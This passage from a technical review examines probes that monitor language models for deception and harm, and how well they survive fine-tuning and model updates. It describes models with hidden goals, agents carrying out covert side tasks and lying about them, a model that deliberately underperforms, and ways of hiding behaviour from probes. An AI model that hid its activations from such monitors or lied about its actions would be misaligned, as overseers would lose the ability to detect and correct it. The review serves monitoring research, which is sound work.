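| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means recall was only 4 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The scores still separated the two classes somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat answers.

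The Goldowsky-Dill design performed near chance even without fine-tuning, when a system prompt described the hidden belief about the user's gender. Fine-tuning was therefore not the only cause of the failures, since this design could not detect this style of lie even when the model was instructed to tell it. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its later losses probably came from fine-tuning.

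### Eight writing styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how well probes for instructed lies work when style changes. Four Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for an honest answer and once with one asking for a false answer. The probe read the last token of the answer. On held-out questions, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

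Kumar then added a style instruction to both system prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other styles were Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Honest and false answers both changed style, so detecting the style alone could not improve or worsen the probe's performance.

| Model | AUROC, original answers | Average over eight styles | Worst style |
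|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

On the largest model, the probe was no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

To repair the probe, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested it on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.937 and 0.932.

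Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. But the repair experiment also included a probe trained without the extra styles, and that probe did far better than the one in the first experiment. All the figures below are averages over the same four unseen styles:

| Model | First experiment | Repair experiment, no style training | Repair experiment, with style training |
|---|---|---|---|
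| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

On the 27B model, most of the recovery happened before any style training. Kumar attributes this to the change from layer 27 in the first experiment to layer 34 in the second, but does not explain the similar jump on the 4B model. At the same layer, style training still raised AUROC by 0.062, removing more than three quarters of the remaining ranking errors.

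Almost every layer past the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996 on the original answers, so a tester could not have used those answers to choose the best layer. Testers should compare layers on answers in several styles, then use other styles for the final test. Kumar reports only AUROC for these experiments, so the miss rate at a fixed threshold could be worse than the repaired figures suggest.

### From one kind of deception to another

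Kumar built two more datasets of the same size. One contains conversations in which the model plays a deceptive character. The other, which Kumar calls belief contradiction, contains answers that give in to the user and contradict what the model believes. Kumar labeled these answers according to how they were constructed, without checking each one separately.

The table shows AUROC when a probe trained on one dataset scores another, with the 4B model first and the 27B model second:

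| Training data | Instructed lies | Roleplay | Belief contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Roleplay | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The 27B probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on the belief-contradiction data, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. It scored the honest answer higher than the deceptive one in 85% of pairs. Some feature must separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets, but in opposite directions. That feature is unlikely to be deception, and could be something like tone or length.

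Reading the wrong layer does not seem to explain the failures. When Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, average transfer fell slightly on both models tested. However, these averages need checking, because Kumar gives a starting average of 0.602 for the 27B model, while the six transfer results in the table average 0.418.

Kumar also argues that a single direction cannot represent deception. The evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A probe using only the first of these directions had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies. Using the first five raised the AUROC to at least 0.91, and using the first 50 raised it to at least 0.99.

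This shows only that deception is not the largest source of variation; a single direction could still separate honest from deceptive answers. Suppose topic makes activations vary with a standard deviation of 10, and honest and deceptive answers lie 4 apart along a perpendicular direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first principal component follows the topic and gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a probe along the second direction reaches 0.998. Each of Kumar's ordinary linear probes used a single direction and was nearly perfect on the dataset it was fitted to. The transfer table is better evidence that one direction is not enough, because no direction that Kumar fitted worked on all three datasets.

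A further test found no directions along which paired deceptive and honest activations differed more than chance would produce. As Kumar describes it, the test could hardly have found any. It compared the variance of the differences with their variance after randomly reversing some of their signs. Reversing a vector *d* does not change its contribution *dd*<sup>T</sup>, so the reversals affect only the average difference, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first. A direction shared by all the lies would therefore make the real variance smaller than the variance after the reversals. All eight ratios of real to sign-reversed variance that Kumar reports are at or below 1.

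### Correct answers with a deceptive label

Models often fail to lie when told to. In Kumar's instructed-lie data, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, depending on the model. The true share may be higher, because Kumar's check searched only for the exact words of the reference answer. When a model answered "World War II" and the reference was "WWII", the check counted the answer as a successful lie.

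The probe did not distinguish failed lies from successful ones. On the 27B model, AUROC was 1.000 on questions where the model lied successfully and 0.998 where it gave the correct answer. On the 4B model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

If the probe is meant to detect false statements, these correct answers should count as honest. On the 27B model, they made up 384 of the 1,000 answers labelled deceptive. Suppose a probe flags every answer that follows an instruction to deceive and no others. Its AUROC is 1 with the original labels, but relabelling the 384 answers as honest lowers it to 0.86 and gives the probe a false-positive rate of 28% (384 of 1,384).

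Kumar considers two explanations. The probe may detect an intention to deceive, which the model can have even when it fails to produce a falsehood, or it may just detect the deceptive system prompt. The near-identical scores favour the second explanation but do not rule out the first. Kumar ruled out a third explanation, that the probe measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, because removing everything in the activations that correlated with this uncertainty lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

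The difference matters for misses. The table shows the four combinations of instruction and answer:

| | Model says what it believes | Model says what it believes is false |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to deceive | Honest answer | Unprompted lie |
| Instruction to deceive | Failed lie | Instructed lie |

Training data such as Kumar's contain honest answers given without an instruction to deceive and instructed lies, including some failed ones, but no unprompted lies. A probe that has learned to detect the instruction will miss unprompted lies, and testing it on the same kind of data will not reveal this failure.

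### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that operators should stop looking for a universal deception probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B in the style of Goldowsky-Dill, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and each of the other three factors accounted for at most 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts accounted for 71.0%.

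They then wrote system prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe after seeing its results on the dataset. To check this, they chose a probe using half of a dataset, and it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated examples of each kind of deception. The probe meant for that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the best three in only 8.

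Matching the probe to the type of deception helps, though unevenly. Many of the specialised probes also gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 among those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that part of what these probes detect may be a shared intention to deceive.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

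### A signal shared across models and languages

In contrast, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that one probe detected lies in models and languages it was not trained on. Activations from different models have different lengths, so they can't be compared directly. Nyoma gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each activation by its cosine similarity to the model's activations on those prompts. Each activation therefore becomes 48 numbers in any model, so a probe trained on one model can score another.

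The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the lies were about 24 simple facts. Probes trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the others. When the lies in the test also came from a different prompt (a bluffing game instead of a fiction game, or the reverse), the average was 0.821. On Qwen, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

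In all of these experiments, the lie followed a long instruction to play a game and the honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma tested whether length was the cause by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler. The results across languages did not change, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether the original 0.96 depended on length.

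Even with padding, only the lies come with an instruction to play a game. The probe may be detecting this instruction, and Nyoma's steering experiment is consistent with that. Adding the "deception" direction to honest activations produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. Strong additions produced incoherent, fiction-like text, such as "Harmony" for the planet Mercury. The results support a shared representation of being asked to say something false in a game, at least in small models, but they don't show that the same probe would detect a lie the model wasn't asked to tell.

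### Large and varied training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe per model on many kinds of falsehood. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each lie contradicts either something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels apply to any competent model.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to this question can each be true or false, so "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one. A probe therefore can't do well on these transcripts just by detecting a single word or a lie in the first answer.

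They tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored two fixed replies:

contrast score = score("No.") − score("Yes.")

If the agent has worked on the hidden task, "No" is the lie and should score higher than the truthful answer. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the situation that influences both equally. The agent's steps before it began the hidden task counted as harmless, even though the instruction was already present, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

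AUROC reached 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.991 on the BashArena benchmark. Recall at a strict threshold was mostly much lower, as with the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for the largest model in each family. The covariance probe in the table combines the average of the activations over several tokens and layers with a measure of how the activations vary together.

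| Agent | Best probe, SHADE-Arena | Covariance probe, BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 92% |

The best probe design differed between agents. In SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe did best on Qwen and Kimi, but a group of simple linear probes did best on Nemotron. The covariance probe caught only 29.1% of the steps it should have flagged on Nemotron, so an operator who had chosen it in advance would have missed most of them.

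An operator would need to adjust these figures before using them. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so we don't know whether the false positive rate would hold on new steps. The rates are also per step, and Qwen's runs in BashArena averaged about 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per step would flag almost half of harmless runs of that length. The per-step detection rates, however, may understate how often the probes would catch a run with a hidden task. An operator may need only one correct flag per run, and the test counted every step after the hidden task began as a positive, even if the agent was doing ordinary work.

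These agents were still acting on instructions, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that models produced without being told to deceive. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. For all but the smallest of the six models tested, every type of probe separated these statements from truthful answers to the same set of questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that another language model had rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, and assumed that the models knew the truth when they answered falsely.

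A second test used eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. This last one may not have believed it had such a goal when asked. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

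The varied training data may not be the main reason for this success. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how much probability the model itself gave to admitting the lie rather than denying it. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe. But on the agent tasks, the best probes caught more than this measure did.

### Probes that detect the situation

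Fomin, David and LeVi, who studied typing errors in *Latent Undertow*, have also questioned what such probes detect. Their 2026 workshop paper, *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, examines whether a probe can warn of a harmful action before the model takes it.

In one test, a direction separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action begun in the prompt. If the cases were independent, the true recall would be below about 1%. In another test, probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common behaviour. Probes trained on one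 subject area and tested on another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

A third test compared two prompts for Gemma-3-27B that began with the same text. As expected, the activations were indistinguishable until the prompts diverged, so no probe can predict from the shared text how the model's behavior will differ between them.

These results cast doubt on the high AUROCs from Kumar's instructed lies, Natarajan and colleagues' specialised prompts and Nyoma's games, because the situation in those tests nearly determines the label. They are less directly relevant to the agent tests, because a probe can fail to predict an action and still detect it afterwards. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the activations after each action and counted earlier steps from the same runs as harmless.

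### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in how closely their test lies resemble their training lies. Both of Nyoma's games require a false statement about a simple fact, and transfer between them averaged 0.821 across models. The closest comparison in Kumar's data, from roleplay to instructed lies, gave 0.774 to 0.874 on the three larger models. Kumar found the worst transfer when the test lies arose from pressure or sycophancy, as did Natarajan and colleagues. All of these results are compatible with a signal that instructed lies partly share.

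The studies also differ in how varied each probe's training data was. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of system prompts and about 200 facts, so their results show that one narrow contrast is not enough, but not that a probe trained on many kinds of deception together would fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 sources and kept all of them at every dataset size. AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the full dataset, so the number of examples mattered even when the variety stayed the same.

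Adding more system prompts to the training data is probably not enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill design on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The readout may matter as much as the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model about what it has just done and compare two replies, which turns different kinds of deception into false denials. Kumar's probe instead reads the end of the deceptive answer, where style and format vary most.

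The studies also found different effects of model size. Kumar's probes were least robust to changes in style on the largest model, but Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors tended to improve with capability across 31 models, on lies from 64 prompts. Most of the probes in the agent tests also improved with size. Kumar's 27B results are weak evidence that larger models are harder to monitor, because the choice of layer affected them so much.

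### Choosing test cases for a deception probe

A test should include all four combinations of instruction and answer. Cases where the model is told to lie but answers truthfully show whether the probe reacts to the instruction alone, and unprompted lies give the miss rate that matters most. Where unprompted lies are scarce, a tester can choose questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then add a misleading hint that makes it switch. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one of their tests this way. The consistent answers give some evidence of what the model believes, and the model is never told to lie, but it may switch because it trusts the hint.

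The honest examples should involve the same pressures as the deceptive ones, as the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer does. Otherwise the probe can score well by detecting pressure instead of deception, and a threshold set on relaxed conversation may not work when the speaker is under pressure. Researchers should report results separately for each kind of deception, since an average can hide a kind that the probe misses completely.

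A tester should also ask the model directly whether it lied, then compare how well its answer probabilities and the probe's scores detect deception. If the probe does no better, it adds little beyond what asking the model provides.

Some apparent misses will remain ambiguous. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an organism to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the organism behaved like the original model, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in this role. If they are right, these denials are not lies, and the 98% that the probe didn't flag should not be counted as misses.

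## Rechecking the probe after the model is trained further

Changing a model can make a probe miss texts that it used to catch. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it on new data or replacing it with a newer version changes the activations the probe receives, while the probe keeps its old weights and threshold. A probe is stale if such an update has made it less accurate.

Most updates to the model are unrelated to the probe, so any damage they do to it is accidental and often repairable. Training can also hide a behaviour from the probe, which is much harder to deal with. This can happen because someone wants to evade the probe or because the developer used its score as a training target.

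### 2,520 tests of unchanged probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them without refitting after each model had changed. The probes read the last token of the prompt. They covered four concepts: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which resemble its safe ones. For each concept, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers.

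Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Six came from three LoRA fine-tuning runs per model (on general instructions, refusals and the removal of personal information), each used once with LoRA's extra weights kept separate and once with them merged into the model. The last update, QLoRA, fine-tuned a quantised model for safety. Some quantised versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

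Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop:

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
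| LoRA, merged weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is designed to leave a model's outputs nearly unchanged, and it seems to leave most of the activations' structure unchanged too. Merging the extra weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the fine-tuning itself rather than from how the operator runs the model.

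The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because it comes only from safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data. The difference in data may explain part of the gap. The fine-tuning results also come from only eight training runs, four per model. The percentages describe how those runs affected many similar probes, and another run could give better or worse results.

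The damage depended heavily on the concept. The last column, calculated from Duan's counts, is a range because the 16 big drops after quantisation could belong to any of the four concepts.

| Concept | Median AUROC before the update | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 82–86% |
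| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 28–31% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 8–12% |

Duan suggests that probes for personal information are fragile because they depend on small details of a text, which the model may represent along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. One of the fine-tuning runs also specifically retrained how the model handles such information. The XSTest probes, by contrast, held up fairly well after fine-tuning on refusals.

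The probes for high-stakes situations lost more recall than those for personal information, although their median AUROC fell less (0.014 versus 0.089). These recall losses are rough estimates because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. The recall figures also include the quantised models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

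### The signal usually moves

A fall in AUROC could mean that fine-tuning erased the information the probe relied on. Duan tested this by refitting probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still present, but along a different direction.

Refitting the probe is simple when the concept is a property of the text, because the tester can reuse the old labelled texts. It is harder when those texts are no longer available, or when the label describes a state of the model, such as whether it is lying, because the further training may have changed that state.

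Label-free realignment avoids refitting by translating the new model's activations back into the old model's:

1. Collect a varied set of texts, which need no labels.
2. Run each text through both models and record the two activations, *x* from the old model and *x*′ from the new one, at the layer and token that the probe reads.
3. Fit a matrix *A* that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, for instance by minimising Σ ‖*Ax*′ − *x*‖² over all the texts.
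4. For each new text, multiply the activation by *A* and apply the old probe to the result.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the probe measures the first one with a threshold of 2. A harmful text has the activation (3, 0), so it scores 3. If an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the text moves to (0, 3) and scores 0, so the probe misses it. The same update moves two harmless texts from (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The tester has enough information in these two pairs to work out the matrix that reverses the rotation, which returns the harmful text to (3, 0). With thousands of dimensions, the tester needs many more texts.

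Realignment need not slow down a linear probe. Because *w* · (*Ax*′) equals (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x*′, the operator can calculate *A*ᵀ*w* once and use it as the probe's new weight vector. In effect, realignment finds a new direction without using any labels.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71. Most of the repairs were much better than that. For personal information, the best realigned probes had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. For harmful requests, they had AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the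 probes much worse.

### When AUROC holds and the threshold fails

All of Duan's criteria for staleness use AUROC, which can stay the same while the error rates at a fixed threshold change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures how often this happens by setting thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and keeping them fixed through 16 public updates, such as the step from a base model to its chat version. In 18 tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another.

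The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when further training turned the first base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model. Recall also rose in all ten tests where false positives at least doubled, so operators would have faced more false alarms but fewer misses.

The one large drop in recall was more dangerous because an operator could easily have mistaken it for an improvement. Between two versions of the Mistral-7B chat model, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, so the operator would have seen fewer alarms.

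Counting how many stored harmless prompts score above the old threshold reveals most such changes. Across the layers of the models in the first group of updates, this check identified 94% of cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and it correctly passed 89% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Setting a new threshold on the same prompts brought the false-positive rate back to the target. The stored prompts have to come from the same kind of traffic that was used to set the original threshold, and nobody outside the monitoring team should be able to alter them.

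An operator who realigns a probe should still reset its threshold. The researchers tried two kinds of map on 27 combinations of updated model and dataset. One was fitted by least squares with a penalty on large entries, and the other could only rotate or reflect the activations. After realignment, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the first kind and in 13 with the second.

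Even brief fine-tuning can move a probe's false-positive rate far from its target. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either of two safety datasets, the rate moved 5 to 7 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as it did with general instruction data. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, when the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with one of the safety datasets. The researchers did only one training run per dataset, so another run could give a different pattern, but the results do not support skipping the check after a short run.

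### Chat models and distilled models

Tsatsos tested whether harm probes still work after the much heavier training that turns a base model into a finished product. The study applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by training the base models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

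The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate dataset.

A direction can turn this far without affecting a probe if the classes move apart only at right angles to the direction the probe measures. Suppose the average unsafe prompt lies (4, 0) from the average safe one, and the probe measures the first coordinate. If training changes that difference to (4, 2.5), its direction turns by 32 degrees, but the gap along the first coordinate is still 4. A probe trained on the new model could also use the second coordinate, so the old probe may no longer be the best available.

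Tsatsos measured how much the old probes left unused. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the distance between the class means, in standard deviations, is

separation = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.875, which gives a separation of 1.63. A probe trained on the distilled model had an AUROC of 0.881 and a separation of 1.67. The old probe therefore kept about 98% of the available separation. The direction had turned by 35 degrees, and if rotation were the only change and activations varied equally in every direction, the probe would have kept only cos 35°, or 82%.

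The angle between the two models' directions therefore poorly predicts whether a probe still works. Distillation turned directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by comparable amounts. But the results don't rule out a modest loss in the probe's performance. The confidence interval for this model's change in AUROC on XSTest extends to −0.045, close to what Duan would call a big drop, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is larger.

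Thresholds transferred badly between datasets. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models (38–68%) than on the base models (29–42%).

### Measuring distances to fixed examples

Realignment needs a new map for each update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead describe each activation by its distances to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Nyoma's lie detector used a similar idea with 48 neutral prompts. Here the distance between two activations *u* and *v* is the angle between them,

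distance = arccos(*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)).

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these angles in one model can therefore score texts in another. In the main version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't need to find matching layers in the two models.

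They tested whether this keeps a probe from going stale. They trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows how many points of AUROC the unchanged probes lost (on a scale from 0 to 100):

| Model | Standard probe | Anchors, six layers combined | Anchors, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
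| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

The combined version lost much less than the standard probes, but the anchors may not be the main reason. On the 7B model, anchored probes that read one layer did worse than standard probes, so combining layers seems to matter a great deal. A standard probe that read all six layers would have been a fairer comparison.

Anchored probes can also transfer between unrelated models. In each main group of tasks, they kept an average of at least 85% of their original above-chance AUROC. Recall fell more than AUROC. In one test, a probe predicted whether a model would judge its own answer to be safe. Transfer lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and its recall at a 10% false positive rate from 99.5% to 76.0%.

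Transfer sometimes failed completely. When Bakker and Louizos applied probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct to GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC was about 0.52. Probes trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was present in the model, but the transferred probes did not detect it. An operator could not have discovered this failure from the unlabelled anchors.

### Why the estimates differ

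Part of the disagreement over how fragile probes are may come from the choice of layer. Duan averaged results over six fixed layers, and Bakker and Louizos, who used the same six, also found large losses for standard probes. Tsatsos and *Operating-Point Failure* used the layer that worked best on the original model and found much smaller losses in AUROC. Their probes also averaged activations over several tokens, while Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, where activations reflect whether the model is about to refuse as well as what the request means. None of the studies varied these choices while keeping the update the same, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

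The type of concept doesn't reliably predict how stable a probe will be either. XSTest probes were the most stable in Duan's benchmark, yet Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes on the same prompts and the same 7B model lost 5 to 8 points after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals. The two studies used different training data, and operators often won't know in advance which data will affect a particular probe.

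### Training that hides the signal

Kumar summarises research showing that deliberately optimised inputs or fine-tuning can push the recall of near-perfect probes towards zero while the unwanted behaviour remains. Researchers call the resulting activations obfuscated because the probe no longer detects the concept in them.

This is possible because a linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to *w*. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to *w*. The model's behaviour can depend on many of those directions, as well as on other tokens and layers. Suppose a later layer produces a behaviour whenever the sum of two coordinates reaches 4, while the probe measures only the first coordinate. The activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) both lead to the behaviour, but the probe scores them 4 and 0 respectively.

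Adding linear probes measures more directions, but a hundred of them would still leave at least 3,996 unmeasured. A non-linear probe still reduces the activation to one score. This argument doesn't prove that every behaviour can be hidden, because lowering the score would also weaken the behaviour if the later layers relied only on the direction that the probe measures.

Kramár and colleagues say that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the detector. They also cite an argument that preventing such attacks may be impossible. A miss rate measured on paraphrases, translations or ordinary updates is therefore weak evidence of how often a probe would miss someone who is trying to evade it.

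A developer can also unintentionally make a probe unreliable by training a model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that used probe scores as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but kept giving harmful answers, and their average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

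The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. Harmfulness fell substantially, and a reasoning model's score on a test of honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes fitted to the trained models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training.

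This partly answers a question that Kumar raises. Earlier studies of training against probes tested only the probe that the training penalised, so it was unknown whether a new probe could recover the signal. In these experiments, a new probe could. But the aim was to change the behaviour rather than hide it, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves open what stronger optimisation would do. In the main comparison, the new harmfulness probes were also trained and tested on answers from an existing dataset. Their results show that the model still represents harm in those answers, but not that a probe would detect harm in text the trained model writes itself.

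The less harmful models almost never refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. A developer who looked only at probe scores, without reading the outputs, would not have known whether the models had learned to decline harmful requests or to misread them.

### What to check after each update

Operators should fully recheck their probes after every fine-tuning run and every new model version. They should do at least a quick check after quantisation, since it caused a big drop in performance for up to 3.3% of probes in Duan's benchmark. Operators with many probes may need to decide which to check first, and Duan trained a predictor for this using only information available before the update is tested. When operators could check 30% of the cases, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the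 alternatives. On a model it wasn't trained on, it did little better than a simple lookup table. Duan recommends using it to set priorities, not to decide that a probe is safe.

Before the update, the operator needs to store harmless texts to set the threshold, labelled harmful texts to measure recall, and the old model's activations on a varied set of texts for realignment. The harmful texts should cover each category of harm separately. *Operating-Point Failure* describes a deliberately altered update that lowered recall in one category while overall AUROC and the scores of harmless prompts stayed within their normal limits. A check on stored harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss.

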